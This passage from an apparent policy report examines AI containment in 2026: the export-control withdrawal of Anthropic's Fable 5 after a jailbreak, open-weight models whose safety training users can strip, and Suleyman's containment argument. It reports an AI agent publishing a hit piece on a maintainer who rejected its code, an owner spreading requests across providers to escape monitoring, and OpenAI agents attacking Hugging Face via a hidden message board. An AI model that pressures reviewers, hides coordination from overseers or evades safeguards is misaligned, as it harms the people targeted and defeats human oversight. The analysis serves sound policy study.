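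Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick lifted it while the case was pending.

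None of these doubts slowed the shutdown. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it, so the order can work as an emergency stop even if a court might eventually strike it down.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had shown no unusual ability. When the company repeated Amazon's test, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government did not publicly describe a specific threat. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal did little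 to hinder attackers, since they could have used other models.

On June 12, however, officials did not have two weeks of test results. They knew that someone had found a way around safeguards that Anthropic called the strongest it had ever used, and that the model behind them could hack better than almost any human expert. A narrow jailbreak might have been the first sign of a broader one. Pausing for a few days to find out was defensible on that evidence, but 18 days is harder to justify.

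On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The classifier dealt with the problem that had led to the order, but Anthropic also made promises about future models that went well beyond that problem. The two sides negotiated these promises in private. In his letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic also offered government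 testers earlier access to important new models and a share of its computing power for joint research.

### What made the recall possible

Anthropic is an American company with known executives, and it was preparing to list its shares, so it could neither hide from the order nor ignore the penalties. It also kept the weights on its own computers and those of cloud providers under contract. Every request to Fable 5 had to pass through those machines, so Anthropic could refuse them all without touching a customer's computer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that Anthropic would have lost that control if it had published the weights.

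The recall was also easier because Fable 5 was three days old and Opus 4.8 could do most of the same tasks. Few customers depended on Fable 5 the way the delivery company depended on its agent the week before Christmas. A government would find it much harder to switch off a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years and could not quickly replace.

The order also depended on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the warning that led to the order came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with its own researchers and access to the White House. Nobody can count on such an investor to give a warning about the next model.

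Even under these favourable conditions, the order covered only part of what Anthropic was doing. It applied to foreign nationals, so American employees could keep using both models inside the company. It did not require Anthropic to delete the models' weights or stop training successors. It also could not undo anything users had already done, such as finding a vulnerability on June 10.

Export controls are a poor safeguard against a developer losing control of its own models. Restricting foreign access would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face a month later. The order might even have left Fable 5 available to the American public if Anthropic had kept better records of its customers' nationality.

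### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. The public might wait longer, because the 30-day limit covers only the period before those partners get the model. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

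OpenAI's next release showed how this could work before the framework existed. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and objected to "the government picking the customers". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

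Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, and explains the reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government set the standard for a model, influence who gets it first, and decide when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to a company that refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

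The label fits GPT-5.6 well but Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic had not skipped a review. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. A licence normally sets conditions for a company and protects it as long as it meets them. If the Reuters source is right, Anthropic had something like an approval and lost it three days after launch, under conditions it had never seen.

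Agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read it but most open-source developers have not. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September, which revealed little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, the administration refused to hand over the key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

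Conner lists basic questions that remain unanswered, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer in the programme may still share a model with a foreign government. If such sharing is barred, the UK AI Security Institute could lose the kind of early access it had to Fable 5. There is a fair argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers who knew them could train their models to do badly on them. That argument does not justify secrecy about who makes the decision, how long a review may last or how a company can appeal.

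### The case for an emergency power

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's statement that the company's reaction to the warnings had led to the controls, so officials were apparently judging Anthropic's attitude as well as its model.

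The evidence for retaliation is weak. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and OpenAI soon faced limits too. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether a company friendlier to the administration would have received the same letter. Conner also imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

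Still, no other control examined so far could have removed a model from public use within a day against its developer's wishes. SB 53 allows fines after the fact, and Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic protested the order, but wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress.

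A withdrawal order that expired after a few days unless officials produced new evidence would capture most of the benefit, but Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking a model offline costs its users $50 million a day, and officials see a 1% chance that attackers will use a new jailbreak within three days to cause $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million and a three-day withdrawal costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering even though the alarm will probably prove false. If tests during those three days lower the estimated risk for the next three to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $20 million and the model should go back online. Keeping it offline for 18 days would cost $900 million.

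The administration has since returned to voluntary procedures. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open whether any of this should become law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December and aim to have the committees meet by January 31, 2027. If another jailbreak alarms the White House before then and the developer refuses to act, an export control letter is still the government's quickest tool.

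## Open-weight models after release

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because the model ran only on computers the company owned or rented. Nobody can do that to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for download in late August 2026.

GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose coding model that is unusually good at hacking. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), it solved 130 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved 39. Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 solved 247, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, but writes that the model's hacking ability still grew "faster than we expected".

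When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it withheld the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this was probably the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. During those two weeks, Z.ai had much the same controls over GLM-5.3 as Anthropic had over Fable 5. It could screen requests, watch what the model did, choose who used it and switch it off.

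### What ended with the download

Most of these controls work only if users reach the model through the developer's computers. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine, their requests never reach Z.ai, so the company cannot monitor them or ban the user. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model.

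Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down or require users to update it. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon jailbreak, every user of Fable 5 got it at once. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but it cannot make anyone install it, and the people most likely to keep the old version are those who want to misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights.

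Z.ai still has all these controls over customers who use GLM-5.3 through its own service, but anyone planning an attack has an obvious reason to avoid it. The company admitted before the release that it could not control how people would modify or use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It had also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which is hard to do if the published weights contain the same abilities. Later tests by outside researchers suggest that the weights contain many of them.

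### What a user can remove

An open-weight model keeps its safety training after it is downloaded, because the effects of that training are in the weights. GLM-5.3, for example, still refuses some harmful requests when run unaltered. But anyone with the weights can change them, and AISI finds that users can often reverse safety training easily.

Only one person needs to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, since that person can post the altered model for everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identified thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Hundreds of these came from gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety tests.

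An attacker may not need a version with the safety training removed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with that training intact and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. Security engineers also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that refused all such work could not help them do this.

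A developer can make a safeguard more durable by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Tencent says it filtered the training data of its model Hy4 to remove material that teaches cyberattacks, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (November 2026). A user who wanted help with an attack would have to teach the model this material, which takes more work than removing a refusal. Z.ai included such material in GLM-5.3's training because it wanted a model that could help defenders.

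The licence also remains in force after release, but it imposes few restrictions. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian software company noze, finds that the text follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. A company that rents out access to models and has revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This would cover the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, but not the small hosting companies that an attacker is more likely to choose. Banning hacking outright in the licence would hardly be more effective, since someone willing to commit a crime will not worry much about breaching a contract.

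### Hardware and hosting

Running a large model still costs money, and few people have a suitable server at home. The Chinese company Moonshot AI openly released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model. According to CafeF, it is about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia chips.

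They can rent one at a modest price, though. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the closed models that performed similarly. A thousand attempts would cost $46,000 and $1,190 respectively. Cost therefore limits how many agents an amateur can run at once, but it would not stop a criminal group or a state.

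Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. Z.ai published a version of GLM-5.3 less than half the size of the original, and by September 2 it had almost five times as many downloads, according to noze. Others soon compressed the full model to run on cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Any ability that first requires more powerful hardware may therefore be available on a consumer card about a year later.

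Hosting companies are the most promising place to restore some control, because many users of large open-weight models rent access from them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as hosts. A host can log requests, block a customer and stop a model on its own servers, much as Anthropic can. Governments and the bank that handles a host's payments can also put pressure on it.

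This control has gaps, because an attacker can move to a less careful host or a different country, or buy the hardware. A host that rents out computers without running the model itself may not know what its customers are doing. Hugging Face could delete its copy of GLM-5.3, but it has counted more than 400,000 downloads of the full model in a month. That figure overstates the number of users, since one company's servers may download the file many times, but a few surviving copies would be enough to keep the model available.

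### The lag behind closed models

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The measured lag depends on what researchers test and how they compare the results.

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag was the time since that date. This method favors open models, because Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times to allow for uncertainty and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When the open model had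 to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

Epoch AI warns that public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The leading developers of closed models also have stronger models that they have not released.

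The most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported it in December 2026. Raschka measures the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Most other major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

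An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By December 3, no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between one leading open model and the next, which is one reason it gives a longer lag.

Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July, AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both estimates and may have shortened the lag again.

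### What seven months means

METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, so we can convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. If open-weight models are L months behind, their horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(L/3.6), which is about 3.8 for a lag of seven months. The table applies this formula to METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models.

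| Lag | Factor | Horizon of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 4 hours |

These figures are rough because the lags come from tests of general ability and hacking, while the doubling time comes mostly from software tasks. They also depend on the assumption that open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones.

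After seven months, anyone could download a model with a 27-hour horizon. The best closed models would by then have reached about 104 hours, almost four times as long, but whatever protection people need against the 27-hour model has to be working within those seven months. A hospital that takes four months to replace an outdated computer system would have three months to notice the danger and find the money. The EU's postponement of its human oversight rules for hiring and benefit systems alone lasted 16 months.

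Faster progress makes this margin look larger without giving the hospital or anyone else more time. When the horizon doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag put open-weight models behind by a factor of two. Now that it doubles faster, the same lag puts them behind by a factor of almost four.

When one company restricts a model, it does little to delay open-weight models with similar abilities. Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. About four months later, in August, Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for a web browser. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two testers used different setups and Mythos Preview may be stronger at other kinds of attack.

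### An agent with an anonymous owner

A person can run an agent out of a developer's reach even with a model weaker than GLM-5.3. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a person who understands a change to take responsibility for it. The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and of shutting out AI contributors to protect his own position. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

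The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer and online accounts so that the model can work by itself. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and said they had set it up as an experiment in contributing to scientific software, had not told it to attack anyone and had not read the post before it appeared. Nobody can fully check this account. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

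Several people could have intervened, but none of them was well placed to do so. Shambaugh rejected the code, so the human approval step worked as intended, but the agent responded by putting public pressure on the reviewer. The developers of OpenClaw could change the next version of their software but could not shut down copies already on other people's computers. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog and could have removed them, but only after someone had noticed the post.

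The companies whose models the agent used could have cut it off. But the owner reported switching between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Each would have seen only fragments that don't look like an attack, such as a request to summarise a programmer's public work or to draft an opinion piece. If the owner had run an open-weight model at home, no model provider could have seen the agent's requests or cut it off.

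The only remaining check was the owner, who could have stopped the agent at any moment but was barely watching it. Shambaugh could not complain to the owner because nobody knew who the owner was. The harm was small, and Stix and colleagues would probably class the incident as a deviation. But an agent that sent threats or false police reports could have run under the same arrangement. GitHub could close such an agent's account, but the agent or its owner could open another elsewhere.

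### The harm so far

Evidence of serious harm from open-weight language models is still thin. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use free tools, but open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the attack is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems. In June, Axios saw posts from hacking forums in which users exchanged ways around GLM-5.2's limits. The posts are a reasonable cause for concern, but they show interest rather than an actual attack.

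The clearest harm comes from image generators. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, found thousands of AI-generated ones on a single forum. Offenders were making them with freely available models on their own computers, where no company could detect it. Safeguards on newer models did not affect the copies offenders already had.

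Most of the evidence about language models concerns what they could do. In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the web browser Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and the code reveals where the flaw is. The result suggests that delivering updates sooner after publishing fixes would be a defence that does not depend on controlling any model.

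For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI institutes had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. The network had known weaknesses and no defenders, and the model started with access to it. A company with well-run security would be much harder to attack, but many small organisations don't have that.

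The short list of incidents is poor evidence that open-weight models are seldom misused, because the known cases lean towards closed models. In September, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) observes that the company could find this out partly because it runs Claude on a system it oversees. If someone did the same with a downloaded model, there might be no record for anyone to find.

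Closed models caused the worst loss of control on record, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop its agents because it had kept the weights private, but this was of little use while it did not know what they were doing.

### What openness gives in return

Hugging Face defended itself against that attack with GLM-5.2, after commercial models had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (August 2026) contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, that the argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital, for example, cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

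Both points are sound, and they apply to different defenders. A technology company with its own security staff can use a new model on the day it comes out. Z.ai also says that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, which runs on many servers. Once the maintainers fix such a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they use GLM-5.3. The hospital benefits too, but only once it installs the update.

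More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made the argument about defence in a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks". They have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out access to them.

Open weights have benefits unrelated to security. A clinic can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can examine the weights directly, while METR's staff have inside access to Anthropic only on terms the company has agreed to. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Any company with servers can offer the same model, and this competition lowers prices. When Kimi K3 came out in July, access cost a third as much as access to Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with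 trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Users also gain a kind of control that they lack over a hosted model. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost access to it under the June order, through no fault of their own. Neither Z.ai nor any government can withdraw GLM-5.3 from an organisation that has downloaded it, so the organisation can depend on keeping it. As Chin and colleagues argue, control always belongs to a particular person or group, and publishing the weights moves it from the developer to whoever has the file.

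One argument for open-weight models is that closed models concentrate power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an August essay that it was strange to call "an extreme concentration of power" safe, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. If only three or four companies had the best models, they could decide who may use them and for what, and a government could put pressure on all of them at once. Chinese state media make a similar case for poorer countries. Xinhua describes closed models as an oligopoly that monopolises the benefits of AI.

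In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

That compromise can work well for a clinic that wants privacy or a start-up that wants low prices, because both can do well with a model that is six months old and not especially good at hacking. It works less well for defenders, who are at a disadvantage if attackers have a newer model. Developers can give selected defenders early access, as both Anthropic and Z.ai have done, but a list of trusted partners will always leave people out. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software are unlikely to be a large company's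 first choice.

### Rules in China, Europe and the United States

Governments can do little after a model is released, so their rules matter mostly beforehand. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) point out that open-source technology would receive approval automatically, and think the alarm was overblown. Some observers they trust believe that the ministry mainly wants to prevent the sale of Chinese start-ups to Western companies. Automatic approval would not have delayed GLM-5.3, although the government could later use the same procedure more strictly.

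The European Union exempts open-source models from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but a model that poses a systemic risk loses the exemption, according to TechCentral.ie. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7, its leading model of December 2025. That is less than half the European threshold and under a twentieth of the 10^26 above which California's SB 53 applies. Newer and larger models may well exceed the European figure, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Still, efficient training can produce a capable model that falls below these thresholds.

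American policy on safety testing is the most lenient towards open-weight models. In August, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put these models through its voluntary safety tests, Business Standard reports. A company that hosts a powerful model may face weeks of government review, while one that publishes the weights faces none, even though it can never recall them. The Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, which may protect government offices from a supplier they distrust but does not affect what anyone else downloads.

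The decision to publish therefore rests largely with the developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. If every developer applied OpenAI's standard by comparing its model with the last one released, the total danger could keep growing through small steps that each seem reasonable.

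Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that limit what developers may release openly. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. This could give users an alternative to Chinese models and ensure that each American model is properly tested before release. It would not bind the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI, whose models American users could still download.

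## Suleyman's containment argument and the record of earlier technologies

The spread of hacking ability from restricted models to GLM-5.3 within months is consistent with the view of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, argues that useful technologies almost always spread, that containing AI therefore looks impossible, and that governments and companies must try anyway. We can test this argument against nuclear weapons and encryption software. The US government tried to stop both from spreading and had much more success with nuclear weapons.

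### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

In the opening of *The Coming Wave*, reprinted by Porchlight Books, Suleyman writes that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it spreads widely. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and treats AI combined with synthetic biology as the 25th, according to US Air Force Captain Brad Worley's review of the book for Air University. Attempts to hold technologies back have mostly failed, and Suleyman's examples include the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press.

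The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because a technology counts as general-purpose only after many people have started using it. The list therefore leaves out any technology that people managed to contain.

Inventors also cannot foresee what others will do with their work. In a passage reprinted in Rowe's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. Suleyman calls such harms "revenge effects". The ozone example partly counts against his pessimism, though, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible and largely succeeded. Their task was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes existed.

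Wally Boston's *The Coming Wave*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Suleyman's book, lists his four reasons why AI will be harder to contain than the printing press. AI has so many uses that a rule written for one will miss the others. It improves faster than rules can change. It lets a few people cause harm that once required a large organisation, and it can act without anyone's immediate approval. Events since 2023 have supported all four. For example, an attempt to break into a simulated company network can now cost little more than a dollar, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

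The incentives to build AI are also very strong. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, researchers expect to publish what they find, and companies see a chance of enormous profits. Suleyman cites a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

He nevertheless thinks containment must be possible because he finds the alternatives unacceptable. If everyone has such powerful tools, someone will eventually use them to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. A government could try to prevent this by watching everybody, but Suleyman considers a surveillance state another kind of disaster. He also rejects halting new technology, because countries with shrinking populations will need it to maintain their living standards. He therefore seeks a narrow path between chaos and authoritarian rule.

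This is a good reason to attempt containment, but it does not show that the attempt can succeed. Suleyman writes that the world urgently needs a plan for containment but admits that "right now no one has such a plan" (quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*).

### Ten steps, few of them limits

The book ends by proposing ten steps. Some prescribe processes such as testing or reporting, while others would limit what a developer can physically or legally do.

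| Step | What Suleyman proposes | Process or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Research on the scale of the Apollo programme | Neither, though it could produce technical limits |
| Audits | Checks of what models can do and whether safeguards work | Process |
| Choke points | Use control over scarce hardware to slow development | Physical limit |
| Makers | Critics help to build the technology | Neither |
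| Businesses | Companies that pursue a purpose as well as profit | Mostly process |
| Governments | Build expertise in the state, regulate and license | Process, plus a legal limit if the state can refuse a licence |
| Alliances | Treaties on the most dangerous abilities | Legal limit |
| Culture | Developers openly admit failures | Process |
| Movements | The public demands control | Neither |
| Coherence | Make the other steps reinforce one another | Neither |

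Choke points are the only step that would directly restrict what a developer can physically do. Suleyman told Axios in 2023 (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*) that the thinking behind US export controls against China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He wanted governments to license such systems and pointed to aircraft, which strict licensing has made extremely safe. That example does not show that licensing can keep a technology scarce.

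The audit step could become a limit if it worked as Boston describes, with mathematical proof that a model's actions will stay within set bounds. Nobody can yet provide such a proof for a large model. An ordinary audit can reveal that a model is dangerous, but the developer can still release it unless the law makes release depend on the result.

Suleyman wants to slow development to gain time for the other steps, and does not expect delay itself to solve the problem. Several of these steps, such as a treaty or a public movement, could take decades.

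### What Suleyman holds now

Suleyman told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the main threat to the stability of states was the spread of power to small groups, not the existence of the models (*Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, 2023). He called the debate about superintelligence a distraction. He thought AI that pursued its own goals might become a legitimate concern in eight to twelve years; OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three years after the interview.

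Suleyman was also building very large models at his own company, Inflection, and argued that refraining would not make anyone else less likely to build them. Anthropic later used the same reasoning to drop its promise to pause.

Suleyman now worries much more about the models themselves. In January 2026 he wrote that containment has to come before alignment, because "you can't steer something you can't control". According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he now uses containment to mean setting boundaries on an AI system, restricting its agency and enforcing those constraints. Alignment means getting the system to act in humanity's interests.

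This idea is narrower than the containment in his book, which concerned society's ability to limit a whole technology. A company could keep its own model within strict boundaries while competitors released similar models without any. It could also contain its model perfectly until someone stole the weights.

In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft bars models from resisting or evading shutdown and from expanding their own goals. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that the draft also includes independent checks, thresholds based on training compute, and a requirement that models communicate with one another in a form people can understand. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes an accompanying essay in which Suleyman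 wrote that the company would "happily trade some autonomy for control".

Microsoft's code would have prohibited much of what OpenAI's agents did in July, including their use of a hidden message board. But OpenAI had not authorised that behaviour either, and a rule against resisting shutdown works only if training or software makes the model obey it. Microsoft can also rewrite its code, as Anthropic rewrote its safety policy.

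Suleyman wants companies to tell responsible third parties what their models can do. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman sees several obstacles to this, such as finding a neutral evaluator and deciding what access it should have. He also supports regulation, and told CNBC that it was "not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

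On November 30, Suleyman told Axios that if companies cannot align a model, they should not build it and "should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI* (2026). A year earlier, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he made a similar pledge not to continue developing a system that could "run away from us". As reported, neither statement specifies a test for when Microsoft must stop, or anyone outside the company who could apply one.

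### Why ten states got the bomb, and not twenty-five

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and some of its policymakers expected to keep a monopoly indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, although dozens had the ability. South Africa later gave up its weapons.

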